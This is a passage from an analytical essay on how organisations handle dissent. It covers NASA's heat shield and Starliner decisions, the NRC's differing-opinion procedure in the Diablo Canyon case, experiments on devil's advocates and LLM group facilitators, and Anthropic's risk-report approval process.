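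Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but did not say what form it would take. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Boeing said it had made significant cultural changes and remained committed to NASA's plan for two crew providers. The goal of having two providers, which had influenced the earlier decisions, was therefore still in place.

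### A hearing after the decision: the Artemis II heat shield

Artemis II was to take four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion capsule. Orion's heat shield had lost chunks of material on the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022. According to Jatan's *Moon Monday #257*, NASA concluded that the material was not porous enough to let hot gas escape, so pressure built up and cracked it. NASA kept the same kind of shield for Artemis II but planned a gentler path through the atmosphere. Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic in *Artemis II's last test* that some material might still come off, but much less than before.

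The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist who had been a NASA research scientist for two decades. He said he had spent months warning NASA's leaders without success, according to AccuWeather. Other critics pointed out that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it on another uncrewed flight. One of them told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed but the risk was still too high.

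Isaacman arranged a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026, soon after he took office. He invited the engineers who had investigated the shield, the chair of an independent review team, and the former astronauts Camarda and Danny Olivas. He also invited two reporters, which few organisations do when they argue about safety with their critics. One of the reporters, Berger, described the meeting in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*.

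But Isaacman had already accepted the decision to fly. Camarda complained in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that the meeting began with a declaration that the decision was final, and that he was not allowed to present his case. A more sympathetic account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions*, also says that Isaacman announced his acceptance at the outset, and adds that he hoped access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns.

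The meeting may still have been useful. NASA's engineers had studied what would happen if large chunks of the shield came off completely. The blogger at Behind the Black, who had opposed a crewed flight, wrote that the report of the meeting had eased his fears somewhat. According to The Week's *NASA’s lunar rocket is surrounded by safety concerns*, Olivas had served on the independent review and called the shield "deviant". New Space Economy, a less established source, reports that he later supported the flight plan after deeper analysis. If that is right, at least one serious critic changed his mind because of evidence.

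Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so he had no right to a jointly written document or a series of appeals. O'Connor and Scolese had argued with Griffin before he decided, while Camarda met Isaacman after the decision. Officials can explain a decision at that stage but are unlikely to change it. NASA rolled the rocket to the launch pad nine days after that meeting, when starting again with a different shield would have been extremely disruptive.

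The investigation of the shield had already significantly delayed the mission, according to The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024), so it would be wrong to conclude that NASA ignored the problem to save time. Schedule pressure more plausibly affected which remedies looked reasonable. NASA could change the capsule's path without replacing the shield, whereas a new shield or another uncrewed flight would have delayed the mission much longer. Critics who wanted a new shield or another uncrewed flight needed a hearing before NASA chose a remedy.

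By May 2026, after the mission, Isaacman was describing human flights to the Moon as operational. One successful re-entry provides as little evidence about whether the critics' estimates were right as Discovery's return did in 2006.

### The chief engineer's second job

NASA (2026) announced on 22 May that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, was now also chief engineer, one of the posts that the dissent procedure relies on. It said this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

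Under the existing rules, the Administrator delegates engineering authority to the associate administrator, who passes it to the chief engineer. Kshatriya now holds both posts. An engineer who lost an appeal to the chief engineer used to be able to take it to a separate official before the Administrator. Now the Administrator is the next independent person to hear it. The associate administrator also normally chairs the council that oversees NASA's programmes and monitors their performance. Kshatriya used to run the office in charge of Artemis, so some engineering disputes may concern choices he made or defended there.

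One argument for the change is that Kshatriya no longer directly manages most of the people he checks, because NASA's mission directorates, which run its programmes, now report to the Administrator. Another is that a chief engineer who is also one of NASA's most senior officials will be hard to ignore. The study of American banks found that those with powerful risk officers had lower risk. But the reorganisation is also meant to speed up NASA's work. Isaacman said that merging the two human spaceflight directorates would "accelerate decision making", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

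In 2006 the chief engineer and the chief of safety could each refuse to concur, and neither also oversaw the programmes. The safety and medical authorities still have their own chiefs, so a dissenter can seek their support. Support is easier to win for a hazard that clearly endangers a crew, such as falling foam, than for a doubtful engineering calculation that nobody has yet recognised as a safety problem.

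## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a formal procedure for differing opinions

The Differing Professional Opinion programme at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, lets staff challenge a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC first asks a panel of colleagues to study the dispute, whereas a dissenting engineer at NASA argues before one manager after another. In March 2026, while the White House was pressing it to license reactors faster, the NRC cut its target for deciding these cases from 135 business days to between 11 and 21.

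### From filing to appeal

The agency's management directive, NRC (2023), sets out the procedure as it stood before that change. Any employee, including a manager, can file, except commissioners and staff in certain confidential or policy-making posts. Contractors can also file but cannot appeal. The disputed position must relate to the agency's mission, and the NRC expects filers to have raised the matter informally first. It sends personnel grievances and allegations of misconduct elsewhere, and it will not reopen an issue without significant new information.

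On the form, the filer summarises the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and can suggest colleagues for the review panel. Anonymous filings do not qualify, but a manager can file on behalf of an employee who wants to stay unnamed.

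The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list if there is a list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from outside the office that will decide the case, and cannot be the filer's boss or that boss's supervisor. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer first agree on a summary of the issues. The panel should not consider the filer's qualifications or possible motives.

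The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision. This is the weakest part of the design, because that person is judging their own office's work. But they cannot easily suppress the panel's view, because the filer should receive a copy of the panel's report and the decision must give reasons in writing. A filer who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs most of the NRC's staff, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The appeal decision is final.

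| Step | Target in the 2023 directive (business days) |
|---|---|
| Programme manager screens the filing | 10 |
| Programme manager tries to settle it informally | 10 |
| NRC sets up the panel | 10 |
| Panel reports | 75 |
| Head of office decides | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |
| Appeal, if there is one | 77 |

When a case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, but the official who decided the case has the final say on what to release. If staff send the commissioners a document connected with the dispute, they must enclose the file. The directive forbids reprisals by managers or colleagues and lists seven places to take a complaint, including the NRC's inspector general and the US Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency. Filers who lose must still carry out any work that follows from the decision.

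Staff who disagree with a draft can use a simpler route called non-concurrence. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, it is for people who helped write or review the document. They can record an objection before the agency settles its position, and the objection may accompany the document. For example, in a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about one of the changes. Non-concurrence comes early enough to change a decision, but it does not give the objector an independent panel.

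### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon faults

Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The 2008 discovery of the Shoreline fault led to new studies of the local earthquake risk. The agency released many of its emails and memos about the resulting dispute in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*.

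Diablo Canyon's licence required its safety equipment to survive a "safe shutdown earthquake" with a peak ground acceleration of 0.40 g, or 40 percent of the acceleration due to gravity. The new studies gave peaks of 0.60 to 0.68 g for three nearby faults. PG&E instead compared these with a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault, which the licence also covered, and concluded that the plant had a margin of safety.

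Peck thought this was the wrong comparison, because engineers had used more lenient assumptions for the Hosgri earthquake. For the loop that carries cooling water through the reactor, they assumed 4 percent damping in the Hosgri earthquake but only 1 percent in the safe shutdown earthquake. Damping is the rate at which a structure loses energy as it shakes, so a higher figure reduces the calculated shaking. The Hosgri calculation also left out the forces from a broken coolant pipe. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri test and still fail the safe shutdown test, even though the safe shutdown earthquake involved less ground motion.

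The licence required both tests, and PG&E had not repeated the safe shutdown test with the new figures. Peck argued that the plant should stop running until either PG&E showed that its safety equipment would still work or the NRC granted an exemption. He told the programme manager that his filing was "really not about seismic technical issues" but about how the agency enforced its licences.

Peck and his fellow inspectors had already recommended enforcement action in February 2011, and he had filed a non-concurrence in 2012. Peck said that the specialist most responsible for the agency's position was also the main contributor to its reply, and that she had made allegations about him to the inspector general, who cleared him. PG&E had meanwhile asked the NRC to let the Hosgri earthquake count as the safe shutdown earthquake. Peck thought approval would have settled many of his concerns, but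 the NRC asked PG&E to withdraw the request.

Peck filed his differing opinion on 19 July 2013. The programme manager sent it to Eric Leeds, the head of reactor regulation, because it challenged positions Leeds's own organisation had established. Peck had some say in who would judge his case, but no veto. He objected to one proposed panel member who worked in the same division as the specialist. The programme manager suggested a replacement, who Peck pointed out had the same potential conflict. Peck accepted the panel on the understanding that the specialist would have no part in the review.

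At the time, the NRC aimed to decide such cases within 120 calendar days. It extended the deadline in Peck's case four times, citing staff leave, a government shutdown, competing work, the complexity of the issue and the wait for information from PG&E. Leeds's office issued its decision on 29 May 2014, 302 days after the agency accepted the filing. Peck's appeal took another 77 days, just within the target for appeals.

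The panel ruled against Peck, according to the local newspaper New Times, and on 9 September the executive director rejected his appeal. The plant did not have to close. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations. A summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains* says that no immediate or significant safety issues were noted, although Peck warned that running a plant outside its design limits erodes its safety margins.

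Outside critics thought Peck was right. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* argued that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital components, and that some of its other evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept. These criticisms do not show that the plant was likely to fail in an earthquake, but a plant that would probably survive one may still not comply with its licence. Peck had complained that the reply to his non-concurrence confused probable survival with compliance.

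The public heard about the filing only because it leaked. Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) accused the NRC of suppressing it for more than a year. The agency's rules kept open cases internal, which protects filers as well as managers but also kept people living near the plant from learning of the dispute while it might still affect the outcome. The NRC published the file on 10 September, the day after the final decision.

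### How often staff use it, and what they fear

Staff use the two routes a combined total of about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. Such low use could mean that informal discussion resolves most disagreements, as the agency hopes, or that staff are reluctant to file.

There seems to be no published count of how many filings changed a decision, and a count based on the public files would be misleading. If a filer and the responsible manager reach an agreement early, the filer withdraws the case, and the NRC keeps withdrawn files internal. The public files can therefore include a long, unsuccessful case such as Peck's but omit some of the programme's quickest successes.

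Critics say formal dissent procedures mark their users as troublemakers. The NRC completed a study of reprisal and its chilling effect in 2018 and revised the programme partly in response. Under the 2023 directive, managers should consider rewarding useful dissent and must not count participation in the programme against anyone in performance appraisals. During Peck's case, the programme manager asked that staff refer to Peck only as "the DPO submitter" and that managers discourage "hallway talk". Peck still worked for the NRC as an instructor when he lost his appeal, whereas OceanGate had fired Lochridge within days of his report.

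Even with these protections, a colleague may easily guess who wrote an unnamed filing on a specialised subject, and the directive warns that a public records request could reveal the filer's identity.

A second criticism is that the programme comes too late, since staff can use it only after the agency has adopted a position. The NRC's answer is non-concurrence, which applies to drafts, but Peck's experience suggests that this is only a partial answer because early objections also need an independent reader. He objected early, but the reply came largely from the person whose view he was disputing, and he got a panel only through the slower procedure. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found a more basic problem and recommended that managers define what they expected of non-concurrence and explain it clearly to staff.

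### Faster reviews and a less independent agency

The new deadlines could make dissent more useful. The ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to the opinions' safety significance. Former commissioners, senior leaders and staff also discussed reforming the programme at a workshop in June 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

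Nuclear News reported that under the March 2026 revision, the NRC aims to finish non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, down from 59. Staff will work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal duties, which should remove some of the delays that Peck faced. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant" and that the reviews would be just as thorough.

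There is little evidence for that so far. King cited two pilots, which took 7.5 business days on average, but both were non-concurrences. A differing opinion requires a panel to learn the subject and sometimes to get information from a plant's owner. The 2023 directive allowed 75 business days for the panel's report alone, so finishing the whole case in 21 will be hard if the issue is complicated.

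The NRC will also use a new screening tool to rank each issue by safety significance and decide how much effort it deserves. This is sensible when everyone agrees that an issue is minor, but the two sides often disagree about its significance. A screener who shares the agency's usual assumptions may repeat its mistakes and give a serious warning only a quick review, so someone outside the responsible office should check the low ratings.

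The agency's independence has weakened at the same time. Since an executive order of February 2025, the NRC has had to submit its rules and guidance to a White House office, which reviews those it considers significant, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). The NRC's differing opinions programme excludes issues that the agency has no power to resolve, so staff might struggle to use it to challenge a policy that the White House had already decided.

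A second order, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, according to an NRC document on the agency's "culture reform". In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A manager who takes a dissent seriously may now have to justify delaying that work.

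The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* accuses the Trump administration of increasingly interfering with the NRC's ability to set safety standards. Nieh rejects the idea that standards are slipping. He told senators there would be "no rubber-stamping" of reactors that use test data from other government departments, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

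At the same hearing, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. Many of those who left were senior experts, who are best able to judge a colleague's technical objection. Their departure will make it harder to find panel members who know the subject but did not help form the disputed position.

Some of the protections against reprisal look weaker too. One of the seven places where staff could complain about reprisal was a grievance procedure in their union's agreement with the NRC. In a directive on how it writes its rules, NRC (2025) removed all references to that agreement, citing another executive order, so staff may no longer be able to use the procedure. The inspector general can still investigate reprisals, but the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut that office's funding by 24.2 percent.

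## Experiments on devil's advocates, structured debate and red teams

The NRC's procedure starts only when an employee disagrees and says so. A manager who hears no objections can instead assign someone to object, or ask two teams to argue for different plans. Researchers have tested such methods for decades. Unlike accident investigators, they can give many groups the same problem, with a known best answer, and count how many find it.

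### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three of the chemical company's engineers meet to decide whether to restart the reactor. Between them they know seven facts in favour of waiting and four equally important facts in favour of restarting. All three know the four facts for restarting. They share only one of the facts for waiting, and each engineer knows two more that the other two don't.

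| | Facts for waiting | Facts for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Each engineer knows | 3 | 4 |
| All three know between them | 7 | 4 |

Each engineer arrives at the meeting in favour of restarting, but the group would wait if its members pooled everything they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The example adapts one from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which gave two reasons why discussion often fails to uncover the better choice.

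One reason is that a fact known to three people has three chances of coming up. If each engineer mentions any fact she knows with probability 0.3, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and an unshared fact with probability 0.3. On average, the engineers then mention 2.5 facts for waiting and 2.6 for restarting. The other is that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the engineers mention each fact for restarting with probability 0.4 and each fact for waiting with probability 0.2, they mention an average of 3.1 facts for restarting and 1.7 for waiting, so the discussion favors the worse choice even though nobody lies or is afraid to speak.

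Stasser and Titus had 228 students at Miami University meet in groups of four to choose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. When each member had read only two of A's good points, but the group as a whole had all eight, 18 percent of 38 groups chose A. The students knew that other members might have different information. Discussion did not help them, and in one version of the experiment support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61 percent of members beforehand to 75 percent afterwards.

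This supports having one officer read every report, provided that the officer collects facts and not just verdicts. An officer who asked the three engineers only for their verdicts would count three votes for restarting and miss the seven reasons to wait that they knew between them. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

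### Disagreement before the discussion

Groups did no better when their members started out divided between B and C, though Stasser and Titus had expected them to. But they had tried to create the division indirectly, by varying what members read. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked students which of four pilots an airline should hire and then used their answers to put together groups of three. They analysed 135 groups.

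| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same inferior pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best pilot | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best pilot | 42 | 62% |
| All had the full information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is the most interesting, because everyone in those groups was wrong at the start. Disagreement still raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, although the counts are small and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 35 points. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts.

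A dissenter who is right helps much more. Some of the 36-point gain from having one may be due to differences between the dissenting students and the others, since the researchers could not assign students entirely at random. A student who preferred the best pilot even when given misleading information may also have been a better judge.

In three-person groups, one dissenter facing two people who agreed helped about as much as having all three disagree. That is encouraging for an engineer who is alone in objecting to a weld. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, however, only 5 percent of groups with a single dissenter found the best answer, compared with none of the groups whose members all agreed.

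### Assigned critics and opposing plans

An organisation that has no real dissenters, or does not know who they are, can assign people to disagree. A devil's advocate criticises a proposal but need not offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two sides argue for opposing plans based on the same data. At the chemical company, a devil's advocate might point out that the engineers tested the repaired weld only when it was cold. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would use the same test results but assume that the weld weakens when hot, and propose replacing it before the restart.

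Most early research compared these methods with having no organised disagreement. Valacich and Schwenk wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past studies had shown devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance over "expert-based approaches" without conflict. Those approaches are the closest laboratory equivalent to advice controlled by one officer or function. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cited a 1990 review by Schwenk as evidence that artificial dissent improves group decisions, but warned that the benefit might come from the structure these methods give a discussion rather than from the dissent.

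Other experiments compared the conflict methods with a consensus method. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) noted that groups using either conflict method had made better strategic decisions than consensus groups, and attributed this to better use of members' abilities. With both conflict methods, a group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them were significantly better than the average of its members' individual work.

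It is less clear whether to choose dialectical inquiry or a devil's advocate. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reported two experiments in which final-year business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than a devil's advocate or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. Satisfaction matters because a safety officer will need the same engineers' cooperation at the next restart, and engineers who resent one debate may hold back in the next.

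Structured debate can also lead people to share more information without removing their bias towards what everyone already knows. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more of both the shared and unshared facts than groups that talked freely. If the engineers discuss two more reasons to wait but also two more reasons to restart, they may still restart.

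### Assigned critics compared with real dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a real one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes an experiment in which participants sat at separate computers and discussed compensation for an injured person. The participants all favoured a low award, and the messages they received from the other members of their group were scripted. In one version, the other members all agreed with them. In the other two, one member used identical arguments for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

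Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it would help if the group knew what the advocate really believed. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who was working for the researchers. This person appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to come up with more solutions and more creative ones. Asking a person who already believed the argument to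 play devil's advocate removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part, because they cannot persuade that person to change position.

The two sets of studies mostly measure different things, so these results contradict the earlier research less than they seem to. The business researchers compared an assigned critic with no critic and judged the group's plan. Nemeth and colleagues compared an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter and judged what individuals thought or suggested after a scripted exchange. An assigned critic can be both better than no critic and worse than a sincere dissenter.

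Some conflict remains, because none of Nemeth's three advocates made a significant difference to the solutions. Her design may have put them at a disadvantage, because an advocate reading from a script cannot examine a plan and find a mistake in it, which is much of what a good critic does. Also, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues pointed out about research on creativity, more solutions are not necessarily better.

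Studies that tested both real and assigned disagreement favour the real kind. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to seek only information that confirmed their view than groups with a devil's advocate. But combining the two can also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. They were less inclined to persist with a losing option when members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate. This may be because the role made it easier for the others to raise doubts they already had.

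A company that knows of a sincere dissenter, such as an engineer who distrusts a weld, should therefore let that person make the case rather than appoint a colleague to play devil's advocate, who would be a weaker critic. Someone also has to put the arguments together after the disagreement. Kugler, Fischer and colleagues compared four conditions, each with 12 groups of four students. Groups that disagreed and then went back over their discussion step by step showed the most complex reasoning, distinguishing different viewpoints and connecting them. Writing NASA's joint dissent document requires something similar.

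### When the boss speaks first

The groups in these hidden profile experiments had no boss, but early agreement was still hard to undo. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 31 groups had a majority or unanimous preference before they talked, and 30 of them chose the candidate most members already preferred. Suppose four engineers are evenly divided over a restart and the chief executive opens the meeting by saying the reactor looks ready. If that persuades one engineer to switch, a majority favours restarting before anyone has described the weld. Unlike the students, the engineers also have a boss who controls their pay, which gives them another reason to switch, as in Prendergast's model of "yes men".

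Hanson's advice that bosses hide their opinions until subordinates have finished is sensible for groups as well as individuals. It would be better still if everyone wrote down a verdict and all the relevant facts before the meeting, because people might otherwise echo the first colleague to speak. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could identify disagreement only because they had collected each student's preference in advance. A chief executive who did the same would know whether the team had been divided beforehand, even if everyone agreed by the end.

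Asking for opinions helps only if people have psychological safety, the belief that they can speak up at work without being punished or humiliated. Morrison and Milliken's interviews and the cases of Columbia and OceanGate show that fear and deference can keep people quiet, but not how much a friendlier manager would improve decisions. Even a team that feels safe may discuss only the facts that everyone already knows.

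Experiments can reproduce hierarchy, at least roughly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of four and randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". They then tested two ways an AI system could help a junior who disagreed.

In one condition, the system posted its own counterarguments to the group chat every eight turns. This made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. In the other condition, juniors could also send the system a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior. Lee and colleagues expected this to make juniors feel safer. Juniors took part more, but their psychological safety and satisfaction fell.

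A likely explanation is that juniors lost control of their own arguments and saw senior colleagues treat them as the opinions of a machine. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that anonymity is enough to protect a dissenter. A manager who files for an unnamed NRC employee can at least defend the argument and has some standing in the agency. Lee and colleagues compared people's experiences, so their findings do not show which system would produce better decisions.

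### AI systems as devil's advocates

A language model faces no career risk when it criticises a proposal, but it lacks the conviction that, according to Nemeth, makes a dissenter worth listening to. The studies so far reflect both points. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also tested a model as devil's advocate in groups with a junior member. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but the measured rise in juniors' psychological safety was slight and not statistically significant. Another participant said they increasingly ignored the system as the discussion went on.

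*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged groups that were predicting risks. The model's challenges improved the groups' decisions under some conditions.

Two larger experiments used hidden profiles and reached different results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had no help, some got a single message urging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a human or GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator significantly affected the final decision. Groups shared more information, but not enough to find the best city.

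Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. Every ten seconds, the model GPT-5 checked the chat and scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It acted only if the best score was above 70 out of 100. It had no information about the candidates' qualities, so it could not supply the answer.

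Of the 46 groups without the model, 15 (32.6 percent) succeeded. One version of the facilitator wrote privately to each member, and the other wrote to the whole group. With each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) succeeded, and the odds of success were 2.69 times as high as without the model (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence for devil's advocates. Most groups received both summaries and counterarguments, so the results don't show how much the counterarguments contributed. A group also succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so an unassisted group failed even if two of its members had found that candidate. The model more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the last member rather than from finding the answer.

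Unanimity may suit a hiring committee but might be a problem in a safety review, because a facilitator that helped the chemical company's engineers agree could keep the sixth engineer's objection from reaching the chief executive. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of only 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, though this was more than the 1.7 revealed without the model. A model that has only what people have typed can prompt them for the missing facts but cannot supply them. To provide a real second assessment of the weld, it would need its own access to the inspection data, not just the safety officer's summary.

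### What a test of red teams would need

These experiments are most relevant to red teams that attack a plan or an argument, such as those Hallett recommended for Britain's emergency plans. Nemeth mentions that Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie proposed red teaming as a stronger form of devil's advocacy, in which teams try to defeat each other, but she suspects that it usually lacks authenticity too. Her concern is fair if the members are colleagues role-playing for an afternoon. But a red team can have weeks to work, expert members and permission to request new data, so it could find facts that nobody in the original group knew.

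In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an exercise in which someone spends several days writing a serious case that a decision is wrong and then answers questions about it. She considers this close to authentic dissent. That is her opinion, not an experimental result, but a red team could easily work this way.

To find out whether a red team helps, an organisation needs to compare reviews with and without one, because ordinary reviewers might have found the same flaws. It could take a set of plans with known flaws, randomly send half to a red team as well as the usual reviewers, and send the other half to the usual reviewers alone. Giving the second half extra review time would show whether any benefit comes from the adversarial role or just from the additional hours.

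Such a test would have to be large. If a red team cut the share of missed flaws from 20 to 12 percent, as the second reviewer did in the earlier example, the organisation would need about 330 flawed plans in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A government department does not write that many emergency plans, but several departments could pool theirs, or researchers could plant flaws in short technical arguments. A pilot with a handful of plans could show whether officials cooperate with a red team and whether its reports reach ministers, but it would be too small to measure how many more mistakes the red team catches.

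### From student groups to officials

Most participants in the experiments described here were students or people recruited online, but some were managers. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) used fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning, and *The Boundaries Extended* included experienced managers. These were still exercises, so a manager who criticised a plan did not risk losing a job or delaying a spacecraft.

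The students in the pilot experiment also shared a goal. Each was paid nine euros, and everyone in a group that chose the best pilot entered a draw for music vouchers. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often have competing interests. The chemical company's head of operations, who has production targets to meet, may know something about the weld that he would rather not mention. This problem is probably worse in organisations than in the laboratory, because people who fail to pool their facts when they all gain from doing so are unlikely to do better when some of them gain from silence.

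The benefits of disagreement are less certain to carry over, because the experimenters supplied the dissenters by putting people who disagreed into the same group or paying an accomplice to argue. The experiments are good evidence of what people do once someone objects, but much weaker evidence of whether an official with a career to protect will object at all. The Credit Suisse analyst stopped objecting for a time, and a group can learn little from a dissenter who has done that.

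## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and those who can challenge the decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, asks its staff to criticise each assessment of catastrophic risk before approving it. Their criticism is supposed to reach the top of the company with the assessment, which the Credit Suisse analyst's warning never did. But the two people who approve the assessment, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), do not have to answer the critics.

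Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the rules. The policy is voluntary and covers the most severe harms that AI might cause, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic first issued it in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### The officer's duties

The RSO's duties include:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
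- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls on what the policy means.

In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the chief science officer among those who could block a big advance under the rewritten policy of February 2026, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post then.

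Giving the job to a senior scientist helps because he understands the tests and colleagues cannot easily ignore him. The study of American banks found lower risk where the risk officer had high standing. But a chief science officer presumably also helps decide what the company builds, so he may have to judge research he promoted. NASA created a similar problem when it had its associate administrator also serve as chief engineer.

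These duties also give one person a lot of power. The RSO helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to particular models and hears complaints about violations.

### From the draft to the Board

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. A risk report goes through these steps:

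1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. The company asks staff for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too, and it may revise the draft.
3. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any related development or deployment can go ahead.
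4. The two promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created with the power to choose some of its directors.

The Board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a disagreement after the decision. Directors outrank the chief executive, so they could presumably still intervene, but they would have to reverse something he had already approved.

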